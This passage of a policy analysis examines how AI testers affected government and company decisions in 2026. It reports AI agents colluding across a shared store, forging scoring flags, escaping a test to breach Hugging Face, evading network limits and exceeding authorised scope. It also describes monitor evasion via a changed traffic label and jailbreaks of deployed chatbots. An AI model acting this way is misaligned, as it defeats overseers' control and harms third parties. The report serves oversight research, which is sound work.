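But several of the committee's proposals would work without a foreign agreement. Britain can require a company that sells a model to British customers to report incidents here, admit independent evaluators and protect employees who raise concerns. The EU and California legislated without a treaty, and the companies still operate in both. A British law could also give G20 negotiators a working example, which would make an agreement easier to reach. The MPs insist that international talks must not delay protection at home, and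 recent experience supports them. The G20 summit is almost a year away, and in 2026 models took no more than a year to defeat a test that UK AISI had expected to last.

The government published its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. By convention it also has about two months to answer the business committee's recommendations, so that reply is due around mid-January 2027. The institute whose tests inform the committees has no similar right to an answer.

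## How governments decide when no law ties them to the evidence

No law requires the government to respond to CAISI, the American testing centre, either. In June 2026 CAISI's parent department, Commerce, used one of the government's strongest powers over AI when it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national security reasons. No rule set how much CAISI's tests should count in the decision.

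The department did not publish its order. Three days later, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything in the public record was second-hand and that much of it came from people with a stake in how others understood the episode. Anthropic has since published a second account, and a senior official has answered questions in Congress, but many details still come only from press reports and unnamed sources.

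### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of approved organisations for defensive cyber-security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped Anthropic's staff attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

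Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, which would mean the government learned of the problem from a businessman rather than from its own testers.

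Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and its own employees. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

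On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Another letter on 30 June lifted the remaining controls, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

| Date | What happened | Who had technical knowledge | Who had authority | CAISI's known part |
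|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 June | Testing and release | Anthropic and its outside testers | Anthropic | It seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown |
| 9–12 June | Amazon's finding reaches officials | Amazon's researchers | The White House and the Commerce Department | Unclear |
| 12 June | The order and the shutdown | Anthropic and Amazon, and CAISI from its own tests | Lutnick, who signed the order | Unclear |
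| To 26 June | Talks and partial easing | Anthropic, Amazon and CAISI | Lutnick, under pressure from the White House and the Treasury | Its director held technical meetings |
| 30 June | Remaining controls lifted | Anthropic and CAISI | Lutnick | It had tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |

To restore access to its models, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. At first, Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations.

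CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department, but neither side has published any formal conditions. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter as saying that a licence is "no longer required". Anthropic might therefore be able to drop its promises without breaking any law, although Lutnick could respond with another letter.

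### Competing explanations for the order

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even its own small Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

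Anthropic ran these comparisons and had an interest in the result. It mentioned only minor, known vulnerabilities in its first statement, and mentioned the exploit code only in its second. But Hoefer notes some outside support from at least one security researcher, who saw Amazon's work and called it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

The administration has given more than one explanation. Two days after the order, a senior official blamed it on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House.

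In a third account, from a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had got into Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this concern with it.

The settlement offers some clues about which explanation is right. The new classifier addresses the worry about Amazon's finding, and the promises of early access could repair trust. Neither would do much about a foreign group that had already used Mythos. But American organisations regained access to Mythos first, while Anthropic's foreign partners kept waiting. Mythos already had fewer safeguards than Fable, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave officials no new reason to withhold Mythos from those partners. This order fits a concern about foreign access better than one about jailbreaks. Officials may have had several worries at once, or different offices may have had different ones.

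The factual dispute reflects a deeper disagreement over what a test result has to show before a government acts. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under an *incremental-risk* approach, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow. Under a *capability-based* approach, they act if the model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with Haiku 4.5 could decide the case under the incremental-risk approach but is irrelevant under the capability-based one.

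The incremental approach avoids burdening one company for something its competitors also sell. But a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so if it waits for proof that a model adds something new, it may act too late. The capability-based approach is also easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. CAISI could supply that knowledge, since it tests both American and foreign models, but Hoefer complains that no published standard connects CAISI's findings to a restriction.

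Anthropic is now drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. A common scale would have helped in June, when Amazon's finding alarmed officials but Anthropic considered it minor. However, the first criterion takes the incremental approach, which favours Anthropic's side of the argument, and governments would still have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be before they act.

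### Did CAISI change anything?

Influence in Dahl's sense can differ from one decision to the next, so influence over the order, the reopening and its terms has to be assessed separately.

The timing suggests that CAISI had little influence on the order. CAISI seems to have tested the model before the shutdown, and Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Yet the administration let the launch go ahead and acted only after receiving Amazon's finding. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they told officials this before 12 June, it did not prevent the order.

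Kessler's testimony, by contrast, implies that CAISI's assessment was part of the basis for the order. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. The assessment could have contributed to the order even if Anthropic has reported the researchers' opinion accurately, because a tester can find safeguards very strong and still warn that the remaining risk is serious. But Kessler did not say that CAISI had recommended controls, and he had a reason to present a hurried decision as a technical one. CAISI, which could no longer publish its assessments, has not confirmed either version.

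CAISI is more likely to have affected the terms of the reopening. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House's first response, and his staff tested the new safeguards. The 30 June letter, quoted in News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests someone had reassessed the risk after Anthropic's changes.

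Even so, the political pressure to reopen was strong. According to Transformer, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI could therefore have had a large influence on the terms of reopening but very little on whether it happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that political pressure alone gave a 90% chance of reopening by the end of June, and that CAISI's favourable tests raised it to 95%. CAISI's influence on the reopening would be 5 percentage points. If its advice also raised the chance that officials would insist on a new classifier from 50% to 80%, its influence on that term would be 30 percentage points.

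The classifier is weak evidence for this, however, because it targets the technique that Amazon reported, which Anthropic would probably have offered to block without CAISI's advice. Lists of the department's demands from before and after Fall's meetings would be much better evidence. If CAISI asked for something that neither Amazon nor Anthropic had listed, and it then appeared in the settlement, the second reading would have real support. For now, the second reading is plausible but unproven, and the evidence that CAISI had little effect on the original order is somewhat stronger.

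### GPT-5.6 in the same weeks

The administration treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more gently. It reportedly only asked for a launch limited to approved partners and later allowed a wider release. OpenAI received no public export-control order and did not have to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

The contrast might reflect the administration's worse relations with Anthropic, but timing could also explain it. Fable was already on sale when officials became alarmed, so they needed a way to stop it quickly. GPT-5.6 had not launched, and a request was enough to delay it. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not voluntarily share models before release.

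According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in both cases, so its tests probably don't explain why one led to an order and the other to a request. A stronger comparison would need CAISI's results for both models. If it had found similar abilities and safeguards, the unequal treatment would be hard to justify on technical grounds. If GPT-5.6 had been clearly safer, officials might have reached a sensible decision with little help from CAISI.

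Neither case went through a procedure that would have forced officials to settle such questions. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Kessler said these letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. The department thus also skipped a step at which other experts might have objected. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policy now arrives in private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

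The legal authority is also uncertain. As Reddie explains, export law assumes that something crosses a border, but Fable's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, stay on American servers while foreign users send requests to the model. The department appears to treat giving a foreigner access as an export. Whether existing law supports this position is debatable, and Anthropic complied instead of contesting it.

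### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's response to AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Trump also named as leaders Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent to the list.

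Neither list includes Lutnick, who signed the June letters, or anyone from CAISI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton can still consult the testers, but the president's announcement didn't give them a place on the Force.

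The Force has a coordinating role, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. The announcement does not give it the power to block a model or fine a developer. But its members have considerable powers in their own jobs, and an agency would find it hard to ignore a recommendation from a group that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary.

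The Force has two assignments that could give test results a clearer path to a decision. It must review how agencies learn about AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend improvements, including ones the government can make under existing law. It must also report within 120 days, by around the beginning of February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role in overseeing it. As of December 2026, a separate report on AI risks, which Trump commissioned from his science advisers, had apparently not been published.

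With a good incident-reporting system, Amazon could have sent its finding in the June episode to a known office, which would have passed it to CAISI for a quick check before anyone drafted an order. The Force may design something like this, but its job is also to keep America ahead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". The Force may therefore be reluctant to recommend steps that slow American companies.

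### A slower route through Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took nearly a year to produce its own evidence about AI safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools. The audit began in December 2025, the tests took place in spring 2026, and the report came out on 18 November.

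GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid (MeriTalk, 2026). The developers did not know about the tests. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the project was unusual for an office that normally reviews how the government works.

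GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms gave the investigators information that could help with an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. GAO left its prompts and the platforms' names out of the detailed findings so that readers could not use the report as a manual.

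GAO ran only four tests, one on each platform. If these had been repeats of the same experiment, the Wilson interval for four successes out of four would be about 51% to 100%. But the scenarios and products differed, so even that wide range understates the uncertainty. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests described one moment, were too few for statistical significance and could not rank the platforms. They are still enough to disprove a claim that the safeguards always work.

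The AI's contribution is harder to measure. GAO acknowledged that the details were "not novel" and that many are available online, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). It was worried about speed, because the platforms helped assemble in hours a plan that could otherwise have taken weeks or months. But GAO did not ask a second group to make the same plans without AI, so the time saved is an estimate. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience. A determined attacker might have less experience but could work for far more than 12 hours.

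OpenAI told GAO that ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers, and asked where the details in the plans had come from. GAO referred OpenAI to the methodology and said that ChatGPT had eventually supplied usable information. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), OpenAI later added that the tests used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had made considerable improvements since, including in its GPT-6 models. This is a fair point about the age of the results, but it does not show that the new safeguards would have stopped GAO's investigators. Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also described their work on safeguards.

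Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and she promised that one of its first hearings would examine AI risks. The report may have had little influence on her own views, since she asked for the audit and already took the danger seriously. It could matter more to senators without strong opinions. If all four platforms had refused, those senators would have been much harder to persuade. But a hearing does not oblige anyone to legislate, and no law requires the companies to change anything at GAO's request.

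### What expert findings compete with

The June order and the GAO audit both started with someone getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic says weaker models could do what Fable did, and GAO says much of what its investigators obtained was already online. The June case led to the shutdown of two models within days. GAO found weaknesses in four products, checked its results and published their limits, but its audit has so far led only to a promise of a hearing. The harms differ, and officials may have considered Fable's hacking ability far more dangerous than help with planning an attack. Still, the quality of the evidence does not explain why the response was stronger in June, when the public evidence was weaker.

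Speed is part of the explanation. The Commerce Department acted no more than three days after the release, while the audit and the promised hearing will together have taken over a year. Officials who fear an imminent attack cannot wait for a 61-page report, and a temporary restriction based on thin evidence may be the right choice. But a fast decision leaves testers little time to contribute. Officials could partly fix this by ordering an independent assessment when they impose an emergency restriction, with a deadline of perhaps a week. Testers could then influence how long the restriction lasts, even if they had no effect on the decision to impose it.

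Personal access also counted for more than expertise. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions, and CAISI's director is not among them. Jassy could apparently get a finding to the White House, and the president also listened to the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. This channel has some value, since a serious warning reached top officials quickly. But a chief executive can pass on a finding without being able to answer technical questions about it, and a discovery by a researcher at a small university might never have reached them.

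Commercial interests mostly favoured reopening the models. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, and it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June. Amazon sells access to Fable through its cloud service, so it is less likely to have raised the alarm just to hurt a rival. Once the models were offline, the administration faced angry customers every day, while the attack it hoped to prevent remained hypothetical. Officials in that position would have welcomed a test that found the safeguards strong, so they might have accepted the result readily without being influenced by it.

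The government's distrust of Anthropic predated Fable. In March, the defence secretary had formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that News Anyway says is usually for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. One refused to suspend it, and a judge in the other suspended it. Officials who already considered the company reckless had little reason to accept its assurance that Amazon's finding was minor. Fortune (2026) reports that when Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That sounds more like a statement about a relationship than a test result.

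Independent testers should be most useful when officials do not believe a company, because the testers can check its claims. But this works only if officials trust the testers, and the White House had already forced out one CAISI director over his past at Anthropic.

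## Whether evaluators without legal power change what developers do

An evaluator that officials ignore can still take its findings to the company. For most frontier models the developer alone decides what to fix and when to launch, so a tester who convinces its engineers doesn't need to convince a minister. How far she gets depends largely on what her advice would cost. Developers can respond to a bad finding in four ways, from cheapest to most expensive:

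1. Repair a fault, such as a prompt that gets past a filter.
2. Change a safeguard or a test method.
3. Delay a release, or the training that leads to one.
4. Abandon a model or a training run.

A company with no legal duty to act gains from acting if:

Δp × L > C

Here C is the cost of the response, L is what an accident would cost the company, and Δp is how much the response lowers the chance of that accident. Suppose a flaw adds one percentage point to the chance of a $500 million accident. Removing it is worth $5 million, so the company should pay an engineer $100,000 to fix it, but not give up $200 million in sales by waiting a month. L includes only the company's own losses, so harm to other people counts only if customers, courts or governments make the company pay for it.

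To estimate an evaluator's influence in a particular case, it helps to ask whether the finding was new to the company, whether it arrived before the decision, and whether the company would probably have acted anyway.

| Outcome | Case in 2026 | New to the company? | In time? | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | METR finds gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents | Yes | Yes | Probably not as soon |
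| Repair | UK AISI finds weaknesses in models before release | Probably, in some cases | Yes | Varies |
| Safeguards | OpenAI tightens its rules while METR investigates the Hugging Face attack | Partly | For some changes | Yes |
| Delay | OpenAI pauses training in August | No known outside finding | – | Yes |
| Abandonment | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Possibly | Probably |

### Repairs

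In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could change that label with a single setting and avoid monitoring entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

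The answers to all three questions suggest that METR made a difference in this case. Anthropic did not know about the vulnerabilities, it quickly acted on some of the serious ones, and nothing suggests that its staff were about to find them. They might have found them eventually, in which case METR mainly led Anthropic to make the repairs sooner, which still matters when agents are using the system every day.

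UK AISI has probably prompted many more repairs, but they are harder to assess. Developers' reports credit it with finding several vulnerabilities, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens, but neither figure is a count of repairs. Some weaknesses may take five minutes to fix, but others may be general bypasses that the company can only make slower to find. Such bypasses did become slower to find between generations of models. That would fit with developers learning from the institute, but developers also employ their own attackers, whose work could also explain the change.

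OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it runs a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". It also checks that the model resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so an outsider's discovery can improve later models she never sees. But the phrase groups employees with outsiders, so it doesn't show whose findings led to which fix. Developers could show this by publishing who first found each serious weakness, when they reported it and when the company fixed it.

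### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cyber-security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the agents' behavior. The three published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

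The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They initially had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. This is a small but well-documented case of outsiders influencing a developer.

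They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. The test asked each agent to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to forge the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer never made that check, so the forged flags would have passed.

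The inquiry had serious limits:

- *Scope.* OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.
- *Access.* The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not collect it themselves.
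- *Publication.* OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond a broad description of the terms. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public one.
- *Analysis.* Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. Sol agents had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that the model misled them.

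Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit for the analysis. The admission is much stronger evidence than anything in UK AISI's public record that dependence on access makes evaluators cautious. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, since readers could not otherwise have known.

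A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB's crash investigators, required by law if companies refuse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months, should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the causes.

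### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the investigators. The company announced that it would monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding) or in evaluations. It was also isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

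The outside inquiry could have influenced these changes. The investigators gave OpenAI private drafts before it announced many of its new measures on 18 August, and the company's technical report drew partly on their work. They found that much of the trouble started with agents given impossible tasks, which is consistent with OpenAI's new training on when agents should stop.

But OpenAI had the same transcripts and much more. It calculated that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It also found that its existing monitors, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. After that finding, OpenAI hardly needed an outsider to suggest turning them on. The inquiry probably changed what the public knew about the attack more than it changed OpenAI's safeguards.

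### Why OpenAI paused its training

OpenAI said on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the company's first such pause for safety reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of research projects related to Astra and cyber-security also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard. The largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

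Four things could explain the pause:

- *Internal tests.* OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability. Its safety framework committed it to pausing development at that level, Fortune reports.
- *The incident.* The attack had exposed weaknesses in the systems OpenAI uses to train and test models.
- *Outside evaluators.* METR and Redwood were investigating at the time, but OpenAI did not give their findings as a reason.
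- *Government pressure.* In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that OpenAI told the administration about the delay voluntarily. The export controls on Anthropic's models were less than two months old, however, and OpenAI may have preferred to restrain itself before somebody else did.

OpenAI gave the incident different weight in its explanations, though they are compatible. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. It also cited rapid progress in its internal research when explaining the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* cites both the attack and the evidence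 about Astra.

The combination reveals a weakness in Dahl's formula. Suppose either the incident or the test results alone would have led to a pause. Removing either one would have changed nothing, so the formula gives each an influence of zero, although together they fully explain the decision. An outside finding that arrives alongside an accident has the same problem, because nobody can tell whether it would have been enough to cause a pause by itself.

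Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, contributed more than any other outsider. It detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm.

OpenAI did pause, but only briefly. It reported significant costs and delays to its research, yet it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a month after it said it was slowing down. OpenAI's framework seems to have mattered, which suggests that companies' safety promises can affect what they do. But companies can easily withdraw such promises. In February, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. OpenAI is rewriting its framework now that its models are reaching the thresholds in it.

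OpenAI paused again in late September. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the Press Trust of India (2026) traced the pause to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Both explanations involve an incident rather than an evaluator's report.

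### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

On the same day, UK AISI published its finding that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes attacked simulated outsiders. OpenAI's own test had not found this behavior. UK AISI had tested the model about a month earlier, so OpenAI may have known the result for weeks. If OpenAI made its test harder because of that result, and GPT-6.1 then failed the harder test, UK AISI would have contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 without testing that model.

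There is no public evidence that this happened, and the reports so far credit OpenAI's own testers. OpenAI could have improved its tests because of the July attack alone. Comparing copies of the internal test from before and after the British results arrived would show which explanation is better.

The cancellation may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it first appeared. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model. OpenAI more fully abandoned the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack, deactivating and encrypting the model and closing it to its own researchers. But that model was never meant for sale, and the company had withdrawn it by the time the investigators arrived.

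### Safety committees inside the companies

A developer's own oversight body is in a very different position from an outside adviser. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI reported in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that it was regularly briefing its committee on the new controls and their effects.

| | Company oversight body | Outside evaluator |
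|---|---|---|
| Information | Can ask about anything in the company, but depends on what managers tell it | Sees only what the agreement allows, but can run its own tests |
| Authority | Can press for a delay from inside the company, and any directors on it share the board's power | Can only advise |
| Interests | Tied to the company and its stated mission | Needs future access, and often good relations |

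The committee's weakness is that it may not get the information it needs. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected software and let the tests resume, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. If those leaders had briefed the committee at the time, its members would not have learned about the message board either, despite having more authority than any outsider.

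An outside evaluator with access only to a finished model would have missed it too. She would have needed to work inside the company and talk to the team that saw the agent.

Most developers promise little independent oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often left unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. A tester who brings such a company an alarming result might not know who should act on it.

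### Evaluators with desks at the company

Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company, might bring outside expertise to the people with authority there. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to them. He promised evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft made a much weaker commitment, expressing only general support.

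Charnock and colleagues propose a design for these arrangements. They want evaluators to examine at least three areas:

- whether the company's monitors notice harmful behaviour by agents it uses internally, and whether staff respond
- whether those agents can get around security controls or obtain permissions they don't need
- whether models show signs of deception or cheating during training, as well as in the final version

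Tests of a finished model can't cover the last area properly. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may also learn to stop writing this. An evaluator who saw only the final version would then not know that anything had changed, but one who examined saved copies from throughout training could see the behaviour appear and disappear.

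The assessment would run continuously, since a company's internal systems can change within weeks of a visit. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the system matures, they would also go to a government agency if the company still failed to deal with them. The company would publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress, which amounts to a voluntary duty to respond.

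Companies have reasons to hesitate. Evaluators will pick up confidential information, and courts can demand their records, as when a judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers also exposes its faults, while a rival that refuses keeps its own hidden. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor, and possibly a clause that lets a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them block publication of the worst findings.

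Familiarity is also a danger. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team for a year may find it hard to write that the team has failed. Nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors for this reason. Rotation is harder in AI because few people are qualified and each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems.

The paper's comparisons with other industries support the case for access better than the case for influence. American nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors, and the largest banks have examiners permanently on site. American meat producers may not slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present, so production has to stop if the inspector leaves. AI developers, by contrast, can continue training a model after an embedded evaluator leaves.

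No continuous assessment appears to have begun. Charnock and colleagues describe only METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the six days at OpenAI, both before the September promises, and urge developers to start continuous assessments now. The two short assessments suggest that employee-like access works well for finding faults. Neither tested whether an evaluator could delay a launch, and METR's report on the Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem the company refused to fix.

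### The White House accord's auditors

President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed on dates, CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from reaching systems in unexpected ways |
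| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are due. An auditor who helps write the standards could make them stricter and easier to check, but she would later be judging her own work. The board committee may also have to review compliance on the day the standards are finished, so it probably can't learn much at its first meeting about whether the standards work.

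The announced dates leave open who the auditors will report to. They will most likely report to the company's board, since Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force suggested this in October. Reporting to a board committee has an advantage over reporting to the safety team, because directors can stop a launch. But unless the auditors can also publish their findings or share them with the government, outsiders will not know what the auditors found or whether the directors listened.

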